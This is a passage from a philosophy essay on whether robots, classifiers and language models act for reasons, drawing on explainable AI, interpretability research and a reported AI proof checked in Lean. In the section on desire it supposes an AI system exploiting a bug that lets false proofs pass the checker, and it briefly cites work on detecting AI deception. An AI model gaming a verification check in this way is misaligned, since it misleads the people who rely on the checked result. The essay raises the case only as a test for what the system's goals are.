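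This supports only part of the enactivist position. Evolution is one source of functions, but Hurley also says that culture supplies a richer kind of standard than biology does. If a history of selection can make it true that an animal has made a mistake, a history of design or training might do the same for a machine. Hurley does not draw this conclusion, and someone could reply that a machine's functions belong to its makers, which is the issue raised by Dennett's robot.

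### Language models without bodies

Recent writing about embodiment is mostly about language models, and usually about whether they could be intelligent, not whether they could act for reasons. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent system's symbols must be connected to what they stand for, but that a body is only one way to connect them. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent without a body could have all four. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly holds that we need embodiment to understand human intelligence but should not tie intelligence in general to any particular body.

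*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that language models lack the physical experience that shaped human concepts. It extends the point to robots whose models were first trained on text and images from the internet. Such a robot gets most of its concept of a cup from the web and only later learns to pick one up, whereas a child learns in the opposite order. But the paper concedes that the evidence does not support the stronger claim that a system without a body could never be generally intelligent.

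The order of learning also seems to matter less for reasons than for concepts. Someone who had only read about filling stations could still stop at one because she needed fuel. She might be less skilled at recognising one or working the pump, but it would still be true that she stopped for fuel.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, take a more radical enactivist view. They hold that reasons arise from the interaction between an agent and its surroundings, and do not exist in the agent's head before it acts. In their example, a baseball fielder can catch a ball without calculating where it will land, by adjusting his running so that the ball keeps a certain position in his view. Searle says something similar about his dog Ludwig, who catches tennis balls that bounce off a wall. He doubts that Ludwig unconsciously applies a rule about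 angles and elasticity, and complains that this theory leaves out the fact that Ludwig is trying to catch the ball.

Both are probably right about catching. But the fielder can see the ball the whole time, whereas the courier turned off for a station that she couldn't yet see and that may even have been closed. Something about her, not just about the road, has to explain why she turned there, and the obvious candidate is a belief about the station.

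Pafla and colleagues compare two ways of deciding which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One is a formula that adds a point for an abnormal heart tracing, a point for a blood test that indicates heart damage, and half a point for being over 65. It subtracts a point if the pain clearly has some other cause. Patients need at least 2 points to see the specialist that day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5, which rises to 2.5 if the blood test is positive, so the staff can see that the blood test made the difference. The other is a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

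The formula is easier to check than the chatbot, but neither has a body. In this example, Pafla and colleagues want a definite answer about what would have happened otherwise, and having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for giving one. A human doctor with a lifetime of bodily experience might also say that it depends on the overall picture.

The fact that a language model continues text also doesn't show that it is *just* a device for continuing text. Cappelen and Dever (2025) point out in *Going Whole Hog* that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody infers that it is just cloth and therefore worthless. A sceptic would have to show that predicting text accounts for everything the model does, without assuming from the start that it doesn't understand or answer questions. Searle avoids this mistake by arguing that symbols are not enough for understanding, but many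 people who repeat his conclusion leave out the argument.

### What the account needs

The good reasons account needs only one of the three claims, that rationality does not depend on biological tissue. It explains an action by what the agent believed and wanted and by what those attitudes supported, and none of the objections shows that such attitudes require cells. Boyle's criticism applies equally to any material, Searle thinks experiment must settle which materials would work, and Haugeland and the enactivists propose conditions that do not mention cells.

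The "good reasons" account is compatible with either view of whether rationality requires life. If the enactivists are right, the account applies to the silicon creature and not to the delivery robot, but its explanation of the courier's detour doesn't change. So far, the enactivists have done better at explaining why living things have reasons than at showing that nothing else could.

The account should not claim that action is independent of a body. To act is to change something, and the account's counterfactuals concern what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A program connected to nothing might have reasons to believe its theorems, but it would have nothing to act on. This does not exclude language models, since even one that only exchanges text has users who tell it things and act on its replies.

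## Programs, robots and trained classifiers

If rational agents need not be made of cells, some existing machines might be rational agents. One way to find out is to start with very simple machines, work up to complicated ones, and ask of each whether explaining its behaviour by reasons adds anything to an account of its design.

In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

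The beliefs McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat are not very useful for understanding it. A strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch, which turns on the boiler. Once we know this, we learn nothing more from hearing that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. We might even be misled, because someone who wanted a warm room and felt a draught would shut the window, but the thermostat will keep the boiler on all night. McCarthy could reply that it has no beliefs about windows, but we know that only because we know how it works.

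Reasons are more useful for explaining a chess program, whose calculations nobody could follow. From the intentional stance, we can predict that it will move its king to avoid losing in two moves. The same explanation applies to a program that searches millions of positions using hand-written rules and to one that relies on a trained network, even though accounts of their designs would have little in common.

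An observer can predict a chess program's move and still be wrong about the reason for it. Suppose a program sacrifices a knight, and a commentator explains that this opens a line for its rook. If the program examined continuations that used the open line and scored the sacrifice higher because of them, the commentator is right. If it examined no such continuations and chose the sacrifice because of the pawn positions that would follow, the open line was a good reason for the move but not why the program made it. We have to look at a record of the search to tell which is true.

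### Agents with explicit plans

Some programs keep records that are much closer to a list of reasons. In the 1980s and 1990s, Anand Rao, Michael Georgeff and other computer scientists developed "belief-desire-intention" agents, which drew on Bratman's theory of intention. Such an agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has adopted separately. It also has a library of plans that its programmers wrote. Suppose that the delivery robot works this way and that its library includes these plans:

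| Goal | When the plan is suitable | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | The robot has the parcel | Reach the address, then hand over the parcel |
| Reach the address | There is enough charge for the short road | Take the short road |
| Reach the address | There is too little charge for the short road, and the charging station is open | Take the longer road to the station, recharge, then drive on |

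In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from its sensors, looks for plans that serve its current goal and fit those beliefs, adopts one, and carries out the next step. It normally keeps to this plan, as people keep to their intentions in Bratman's account, until the plan succeeds or fails.

If the dispatcher asks why the robot turned left, the program can answer from its log:

1. It finds the turn in the log, and the step that the turn was part of, which was taking the longer road to the station.
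2. It finds the plan that contains this step and reports the plan's goal, which was to reach the address.
3. It reports the beliefs that made the plan suitable. The charge was 18%, the short road needed 25%, and the station was open.
4. If the dispatcher asks why the robot did not take the short road, it finds the plan for doing so and reports the condition that was not met.

The answer attributes to the robot a goal and beliefs that made the turn reasonable. It also implies that the robot would have taken the short road if its charge had been 30%. Engineers can check that implication by changing one entry and running the program again.

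The log can also show which of two good reasons the robot acted on. Suppose it also had a parcel to collect from the station. Either goal would have justified the trip, but the log shows which goal's plan included it. We have no such record for Davidson's man at the gym, who wants to lose weight but may be there only to keep his friend company.

However, calling an entry a belief does not make it one. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who name a routine something like "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understands something. The robot would have driven the same way if the programmers had called the entry "x17" instead of "station open". The entry resembles a belief only because of how the program uses it. For example, the program deletes the entry when it receives a closure notice, and then stops adopting plans that need the station.

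This robot's reasons are part of its design, so explaining the turn by reasons is compatible with explaining it by the design. The explanation by reasons picks out the few entries that bear on the turn. This makes it true and useful, but one could still doubt that the robot has beliefs or that it acted for a reason.

### Computing without a mind

Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, argues that some philosophers are too quick to attribute minds to insects. A digger wasp leaves its food outside its burrow, goes in to check for intruders, and comes out to collect the food. If an experimenter moves the food during the check, the wasp puts it back by the entrance and checks again, however often this happens. Few people would explain such rigid behaviour by beliefs. But other insects navigate in much more sophisticated ways, and some philosophers have argued that they have minds:

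1. We should attribute a mind to an animal if, and only if, no other kind of explanation of its behaviour is better.
2. Reflexes and simple conditioning are not the best explanation of how these insects navigate.
3. The only other option is a psychological explanation.
4. So these insects have minds.

Aguilera Dreyse rejects the third premise because there are also computational explanations. These describe what information a system picks up, how it encodes that information, and what it does with it. His example is the Mars rovers Opportunity and Curiosity, which could navigate and regulate their temperature partly by themselves. To explain how a rover examines a stone, we have to mention symbols that carry information about Mars. We can also work out what the rover would have done if the stone's composition had been different. But he thinks it implausible that a rover has a mind, and this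 explanation doesn't require one.

The delivery robot's log also contains information about the battery and the station, and we can use it to work out what the robot would have done under other conditions. If Aguilera Dreyse is right, neither fact shows that the robot has a mind. Even by Dennett's standard, it may not have beliefs, because its engineers can predict what it will do from its library of plans, without the intentional stance.

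Aguilera Dreyse proposes that psychological explanations concern a whole agent and are subject to norms of rationality. He concludes that a mind requires cognitive access, generality and integration, which means roughly that the agent must be able to use a piece of information for many purposes and together with the rest of what it knows. The robot uses its belief about its charge only to choose a road. The case for calling this a belief would be stronger if the robot also turned down heavy parcels when its charge was low, warned the dispatcher that it would be late, and distrusted a low reading just after leaving the charger. Engineers could build such a robot, so this distinction between computing and having a mind does not separate machines from animals.

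A program's beliefs may not explain its errors. Angius and Tamburrini (2017), in *Explaining Engineered Computing Systems' Behaviour*, argue that understanding such an error requires the system's hierarchy of specifications, which set out what it is supposed to do at different levels. Many explanations of errors can ignore the physical parts below the level of logic gates. *How to Explain Miscomputation* adds that a system that computes in a way it shouldn't is still computing, so we also have to know what it is computing when it goes wrong.

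Suppose the robot leaves to recharge when its battery is three-quarters full. If a faulty sensor had given a reading of 15%, it would be natural to say that the robot mistakenly believed its battery was low. Given that reading, leaving was sensible. Suppose instead that the specification set the recharging threshold at 20%, and an engineer typed 80 by mistake. We could say that the robot believed three-quarters of a charge was too little, but this would hide the engineer's error. If a courier always refuelled at three-quarters full, we could ask her why, and she might tell us that she once ran out of petrol on a mountain road.

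Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, accepts that there are reasons *why* robots behave as they do, including their programming and surroundings. He distinguishes these from reasons *for which* an agent acts. Oversleeping, for example, may be why someone misses a lecture, but it is not a consideration they acted on. Sandis asks whether a robot can act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

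The log records the low charge and the plan that the charge made suitable, but not whether the robot took the charge to count in favour of the plan. Adding an entry for this would not help, because the program could store the words "this counts in favour" and do nothing with them. People can also treat a fact as a reason without having a separate thought that it counts in favour. The courier shows that she treats low fuel as a reason when she weighs it against the extra ten minutes, or disregards it after learning that the gauge is broken. A robot that only checks whether a plan's conditions hold does no such weighing. It would come closer to meeting Sandis's condition if it compared the drawbacks of both roads and changed its assessment when it learned more.

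Stout thinks that an agent's behaviour adapts to what is worth doing. This suggests judging a "smart" machine instead by how much of what matters its behaviour can adapt to. A smart thermostat might learn a family's routine and turn off the heating when they go out. But it will heat the empty house to stop the pipes freezing only if its designers allowed for this. The delivery robot adapts its route to its battery and to the charging station, but it would still try to deliver a parcel to a house on fire. By this standard, the robot is more of an agent than the thermostat and much less of one than the courier.

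### A rejected loan application

To build a classifier that scores loan applicants, engineers take records of past borrowers, note who repaid, and have a computer adjust the numbers in a network until its scores predict repayment. The trained classifier contains no library of plans. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three kinds of access to such systems. A simple model is *fathomable*, because a person can take in all of it at once. A long list of rules is *intelligible*, because a person can inspect it piece by piece. A deep network is only *tractable*, because we can see every calculation but cannot tell from the calculations how the network reaches its decisions.

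Engineers therefore use other programs to explain its output, in a field known as explainable AI. Suppose that the average applicant scores 60 and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Amira scores 41, and a program divides the difference between three features of her application:

| Feature | Effect on her score |
|---|---|
| Above-average income | +6 |
| Missed payments | −14 |
| Short time at her current address | −11 |

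Are the missed payments and the short time at her address the classifier's reasons for rejecting her?

Zerilli defends explanations of roughly this kind. We might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without asking for a full account of her brain. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. The bank might tell Amira that the classifier took her missed payments to show that she was a bad risk.

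The requirement to track behaviour is important because the table could look like a list of reasons and still mislead us about what would have happened otherwise. If the effects in the table simply add up, Amira would have scored 55 without the missed payments and got the loan. But if a short time at an address counts only against people who have missed payments, she would have scored 66 without them, and we can't tell from the table which is true.

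Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend reason explanations because they want someone to be responsible for decisions made with the help of automated systems. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, turns down an applicant called April because she is a Black woman, and he is to blame. If an automated system had ranked her last because of her race and gender, there might be nobody to blame. They argue that a person should often make the final decision, after receiving the system's recommendation. But that person can be responsible only with enough understanding of what is being decided, and Baum and colleagues think reason explanations are especially suitable for providing it.

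Baum and colleagues' main case is one in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose a loan officer thinks Amira is a good risk. If the officer sees only the score of 41, she has to either defer to it or ignore it. If she learns that the missed payments lowered the score, and knows that they were the bank's error, she has good grounds to overrule the classifier. Baum and colleagues point out that a recommendation can be the best one given the system's information and still be terrible given what the person also knows. The officer can't combine the system's information with her own if she doesn't know what the system relied on.

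Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the view that such methods show a model's reasons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are two main families of views about explaining a decision by someone's reasons. According to causal and dispositional views, the explanation cites the states or dispositions that led to the decision. According to interpretative views, it shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
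2. On causal and dispositional views, the states have to ground a normative attitude. That is, the decision-maker must take something to count in favour of the decision.
3. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
4. On interpretative views, whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker saw things that way. The decision-maker must also have recognisable beliefs and concerns.
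5. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, do not meet these conditions.
6. So these methods do not provide reason explanations on either kind of view.

The fifth premise seems true of the loan classifier. If Amira asks the officer why a short time at an address counts against her, the officer might say that people who move often are hard to trace when they stop paying. If she then explains that she is a soldier and the army moves her every two years, the officer can drop the objection or say why it still matters. The best answer we could give for the classifier is that, in the bank's records, people who had recently moved defaulted more often. That might be a good reason for the *bank* to be cautious. But the classifier has no input for military service, so its score would stay at 41 whatever Amira said.

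Zerilli could reply that the classifier has one recognisable concern, identifying who will repay, and many beliefs about what makes this likely. This description would be informative if it predicted the scores of new applicants. For example, we would expect someone with smaller debts to score higher. But if people with no debts scored badly, we could say that the classifier distrusts people with no history of borrowing. We could invent something similar for almost any pattern, as Opp complained of Boudon's explanations, so the description has to predict such cases before we see the scores.

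The third premise is weaker, because something may be possible even if it is unclear how. On a dispositional view, taking something as a reason might consist in being disposed to weigh it against other things, to disregard it when evidence suggests it is misleading, and to use it in other decisions. The classifier does something like weighing, but Amira's case shows that it can't do the rest. The argument therefore succeeds against this classifier, but it does not show that no trained system could have reasons, because one with more of these dispositions might.

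Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, argues more broadly that no current or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because such systems do not share our "form of life". The loan case gives this claim little support, since the classifier's narrow inputs and single task explain its failures.

### What the loan officer needs

Baum and colleagues could be right about what responsible users need even if Graff is right about the classifier. The officer overruled the classifier because she knew that the missed payments had lowered the score and that they were no evidence against Amira. The first point is a fact about causes, and the second is her own judgement about a normative reason. She did not need to assume that the classifier had a motivating reason.

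*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that we can trust a justifiable model even if we cannot explain it. It holds that effective explanations require motivating reasons, which AI algorithms cannot provide, whereas effective justifications require only normative reasons.

This conclusion goes too far in April's case. Suppose that she has much less experience than the other applicants, which would justify ranking her last, but that the system ranked her last because of her race. Her inexperience would justify the ranking without explaining it. Dray's account had the same weakness. Herbert needs to know what made the difference, and removing race from the inputs might not tell him because, as Baum and colleagues note, a system can use her university, hobbies or postcode as a substitute for race.

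So users need a causal explanation in terms they can evaluate as reasons. Graff also recommends causal explanations, and he warns that if we call them the model's reasons, users may form false expectations and rely on the model too much.

People do seem ready to hear such explanations as reasons. In a 2019 study, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people used the same kinds of explanation for similar behaviour by humans and robots, including beliefs and desires, though at different rates. Like the driving study, this result makes Graff's warning more plausible without showing that the machines have reasons.

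*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who give a reason often go on to regulate their own behaviour to fit it, while algorithms do not. The paper is answering some researchers who say that, since human decisions are opaque too and we accept people's reasons without a full causal account, we should accept similar explanations from algorithms. If the officer tells Amira that the missed payments were the only problem, the officer will feel some pressure to approve her once she has cleared them. A program that explains a classifier's score puts no such pressure on the classifier. Amira could clear her debts, expect approval, and be rejected again because the bank has retrained the classifier in the meantime.

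Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, makes a related point about laws that might entitle people to an explanation. The purposes that make explanations valuable often seem to require explanations that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons inside the network. They treat each neuron, a unit that outputs a number, as a reason to believe some propositions and disbelieve others. They think of reasons as forces that vary in strength and can be added together. Graff has developed a logic that assigns numerical values to reasons, and has sketched how a computer could learn these values much as it trains a neural network.

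To interpret a neuron, Hornischer and Leitgeb proceed like this:

1. They choose a set of situations, which they call possible worlds. For the loan classifier, these could be past applicants together with whether each one repaid. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true.
2. They run the network on each world *w* and record the neuron's output, *r*(*w*). The list of these outputs is the neuron's "reasons vector".
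3. They choose a starting probability *b*(*w*) for each world, usually the same for all.
4. They multiply each probability by e^*r*(*w*) and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This makes worlds with a high output more probable.
5. They measure how strongly the neuron favours a proposition *A* by how much this changes the odds of *A*:

   strength = ½ × log(odds of *A* afterwards / odds of *A* before)

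A negative strength means that the neuron counts against *A*. Suppose there are only four past applicants and each starts with a probability of one quarter:

| Applicant | Neuron's output *r* | e^*r* | Repaid? | Owns a home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | No | No |

The odds that an applicant repaid start even and become 7.39 + 2.72 to 1.00 + 0.37, or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Half the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 1, so the neuron favours "the applicant repaid" with a strength of 1. The same calculation gives a strength of 0.5 for "the applicant owns a home". The method therefore allows for neurons that take part in several concepts, which are common in trained networks. To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors.

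The method was first applied to a small network that identifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, with 1,024 images as the worlds. Neurons in the early layers counted only weakly for or against particular digits, and those in later layers did so more strongly. Each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit and also counted against the others.

To test whether these strengths reflect how the network works, they reversed and amplified the outputs of selected neurons. They then did something similar with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

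| Network | Neurons changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | The 20 that counted most against the digit in the image | For nine of the ten digits, the answer always changed |
| Digit classifier | The 20 that most favoured some other chosen digit | For seven of the ten digits, the answer changed to that digit about 60% of the time |
| Language model, after correctly answering "positive" | The 5 most in favour of "positive" and the 5 most against | The answer changed to "negative" in 97.9% of cases |
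| Language model, after correctly answering "negative" | The 5 most in favour of "negative" and the 5 most against | The answer changed to "positive" in 98.6% of cases |

The second row is a harder test than the first, because there are many ways to disrupt a network but fewer ways to make it give one particular wrong answer. The language model's task had only two answers, so its results are less specific than they may look.

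Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a digit classifier to have stronger reasons, by penalising it when an output neuron only weakly favoured its own digit. It was as accurate as a classifier with ordinary training and harder to fool. When they altered the images slightly to cause mistakes, it was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary classifier. With larger alterations, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%. In another experiment, they trained networks to predict people's incomes and penalised any difference between the sexes in how strongly the output favoured a prediction of high income. This improved some measures of fairness and left others unchanged, without reducing accuracy.

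These results are good evidence that the method finds parts of a network that carry information and affect its output, but they do not show that the network treats this information as a reason. The researchers chose the probabilities that each neuron is said to "update", and these need not be anything the network believes. The definition also applies to things that are not networks, such as a thermometer. If we record the height of its mercury on many days, we can calculate how strongly a given height favours the proposition that it is summer. The height gives us a reason to believe that it is summer, but it does not give the thermometer one. A neuron differs from the mercury because the rest of the network responds to it, but a boiler also responds to the metal strip in a thermostat.

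## Whether language models have reasons of their own

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers open since 2008. The system ran on a language model from Anthropic. Language models are neural networks trained to continue text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out requests. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of its run, and the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof gives us excellent reasons to believe the theorem, but the mercury in a thermometer can also give us a reason to believe something, and the thermometer has no reasons. What would make the reasons in the proof the system's own?

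The conjecture concerns polynomials in bits, which are variables with the value 0 or 1. The value of the polynomial must always lie between 0 and 1. PSI gives this example:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when we flip that bit, squared and averaged over every possible input. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₃ always changes *f* by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2 if *x*₂ is 1 and makes no difference otherwise, so its influence is 0.02, and *x*₂ has the same influence by symmetry. We now know that if such a polynomial varies a lot and never multiplies many bits together, at least one bit must have a fairly large influence, however many bits there are.

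Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains what this implies about quantum computers:

1. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits after looking at the string *T* times. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial that never multiplies more than 2*T* bits together.
2. An ordinary computer can read a bit with a large influence, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat this until no remaining bit has much influence.
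3. By the theorem, the polynomial then hardly varies, so the ordinary computer knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes.
4. For most strings, the number of bits it has to read grows only as a fixed power of *T*. So on questions like this, the quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks.

Someone can believe a conclusion without believing it for the reasons that support it. When Aaronson wrote about the proof of his own conjecture, he had not yet understood it. He believed the conjecture because Lean had certified the proof and other experts had worked through it. Those experts could believe the conjecture because of the argument itself.

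Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss a condition that Paul Boghossian proposed for cases like the experts'. To infer a conclusion from some premises, a reasoner must take the premises to justify it. Many philosophers think this condition is too strong, because it would rule out animal reasoning and people's unconscious reasoning. Taking the premises to justify the conclusion also cannot require a further belief that they do, since the reasoner would then have to take that belief to justify the conclusion too, and so on without end. More plausibly, taking consists in having certain dispositions. Someone who takes step 2 to support step 3 would give up step 3 if she found a mistake in step 2, and could use the same kind of step in another argument.

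A program that typed random symbols until the result passed Lean could print the same proof, and it would have no such dispositions. PSI's system cannot have worked that way, because three days is far too short. It also cannot have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had written one, although it did build on ideas from several mathematicians. When PSI then set the system to work on related problems, it improved the result twice along the way, which suggests that it could adapt the argument as well as produce it. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's own software contributed compared with the model, so if anything here had reasons, it may have been the whole system.

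### Belief

A system can believe a theorem because of its proof only if it has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein first ask whether language models have the inner representations that representationalists require. They survey the main theories of representation and argue that models meet the conditions each one sets. Two especially important conditions are that an inner state must carry information about something and that it must affect what the system does in a way that fits this information.

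Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Millière and Buckner recount that when researchers changed the activity that stood for one square, the model chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained without any of the games that began with one of them played those games just as well.

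Later research suggests that the model tracks the board using many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single method. Its picture of the board may therefore be patchier than a good player's. But the experiments show that a network can learn from text alone to track something the text never describes.

A belief also has to be capable of being false. Millière and Buckner explain how to test for this with grammar. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe finds that its internal activity marks the subject as plural. If correcting the activity also corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. This assumes that the activity has the function of tracking the subject, which training might have given it, much as evolution gives functions to parts of animals.

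Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four further tests for beliefs: a model's states should mostly be true, fit together, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. The first probes for truth did badly on the third test. They could pick out true statements of the kind they had learned from, but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They may have detected something like "a simple sentence that could appear on Wikipedia". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that later studies of larger models found more general representations of truth, but that researchers still disagree about whether these are beliefs.

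David Chalmers wants to study a system's attitudes without making everything depend on this question. His proposed programme, propositional interpretability, would identify those attitudes from the system's internal workings. According to Millière and Buckner, he looks for "generalized" attitudes that need not share every feature of human belief and desire. Researchers could then find that PSI's system treated a lemma as true and relied on it later, without first deciding whether it believed the lemma the way a mathematician would.

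Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model will tell us enough. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. What she accepts can change with the stakes, unlike her beliefs, which should change only with the evidence. A probe might give the same reading for both, so we have to vary the stakes and see what she does. Proofs by contradiction raise the same difficulty. A mathematician supposes something false for several pages and draws conclusions from it, and if we applied the probe only to those pages, we could mistake the supposition for a belief.

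Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start from behaviour in many different settings. They compare it to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had to watch the fish catch prey before they realised that signals covering a wide area are used mainly to communicate, while narrow signals come from prey. This led them to discover a mechanism for filtering the narrow signals. With language models, researchers could vary the instructions, the tools available, or how much of a conversation the model retains. This is a good place to start, but Block's look-up table behaved like a believer in every setting, so at some point we also have to look inside the model. Friedman and Duede agree that this is worth doing.

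Interpretationists can already argue from behaviour that language models have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will probably then say that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. We could in principle explain this by the model's training text and the numbers in its network, but nobody could use that explanation to predict what the model will say next. We can predict it easily if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and has general beliefs about professors. Even if it invents a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, supposing that it has beliefs would no longer help us predict them, and an interpretationist would have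 to give up the supposition.

One might object that a belief must be open to revision, whereas the numbers in a model's network normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do revise what they treat as true within a conversation, when they receive new examples or corrections. The model may forget these later, but people forget things too. This reply is good enough for the proof, because if the system could discover on the second day that a lemma was false and stop relying on it, it had revised a belief in the sense that mattered to the argument.

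### Desire

If we say that PSI's system tried a lemma because it might help to prove the conjecture, we are attributing a goal to it. Goldstein and Levinstein use Robert Stalnaker's account, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They see no reason why these actions could not consist of writing text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have desires.

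Some of their evidence comes from games that economists use to study cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the recipient. A player with a goal might do this, but we cannot tell from it what the goal was. Coding agents provide better evidence. These are language models with access to tools such as file systems and web browsers. They can divide a large task into parts, write code, run tests and change their approach when the tests fail. The simplest way to predict what such an agent will do next is often to ask what would help it finish the task. In August 2026, investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise explained the conduct of a group of AI agents partly by a motive.

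Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The agent's goal comes from its user, each session starts afresh, and the dispositions that training produces may be shallow. The first reason is weak, because the courier wants to deliver her parcel to the address on it even though her employer chose that address. The second is not much stronger, because a desire can be brief, and many human desires last less than three days. The third is more serious. A model's original training, its later training, its developer's instructions and its user's request all influence what it does, and there may be no stable ranking among them. People also have conflicting desires, but we can often predict which one they will act on.

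Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and can work out its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, we are often unsure about both the wants and the beliefs. We can't infer that a model wants to predict text well just because its training rewarded that. Evolution rewards animals for passing on their genes, but we do not infer that a squirrel thinks about its genes.

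The goal of PSI's system seems clearer, because PSI gave it a definite problem. But its goal might have been to prove the conjecture, to get Lean to accept a proof, or to please whoever had set the task. These goals lead to the same behaviour until something goes wrong. Suppose the system had found a bug that let false proofs pass. It would have used the bug if its goal was to get Lean to accept a proof, but if its goal was to prove the conjecture, it would have avoided the bug and perhaps reported it. We cannot tell from the successful proof which it would have done.

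### Intention

Iwan Williams has looked inside language models for states that resemble intentions. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, he draws his standard from Bratman and considers two candidates. The first is the *function vector*. If a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, researchers can average the outputs of the parts of the model that contribute most to the task, then add these averages. The resulting list of numbers seems to represent the task and can cause the model to perform it. The second is the *output feature*, a part of the model's internal activity that directly affects which word comes next. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, these features can represent a line's final word in advance.

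| What an intention does | Whether these states do it |
|---|---|
| Helps to bring about what it represents | Plausibly |
| Concerns something still to come | Yes, at least ten words or parts of words ahead |
| Leaves details open | Yes |
| Settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| Fits with other intentions in a plan | Partly |

The fourth row is doubtful because rhymes that the model does not choose often still influence what it writes. For example, when it has picked "hat" to end a line, the possibility of "cat" can still affect how it writes the rest of the line. Williams thinks this conflicts with being committed to "hat", and concludes that if these states are intentions, they differ from ours.

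Friedman and Duede reply that people often make plans with a fallback in mind. A courier who intends to stop at one filling station may choose a road that passes another in case the first is closed, but she has still settled on the first. This is fair, but it shows only that the result is compatible with intention. If the model has settled on "hat", it should keep to that word when "cat" becomes slightly more attractive, and switch when "hat" becomes impossible. Researchers could test this by changing how strongly the model represents each word.

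Lederman and Mahowald give an argument, based on behaviour, that language models have intentions. They first defend the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on information without having attitudes. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did. They argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning similarly, if the model reliably preserves whatever makes the sentences in its training text intelligible.

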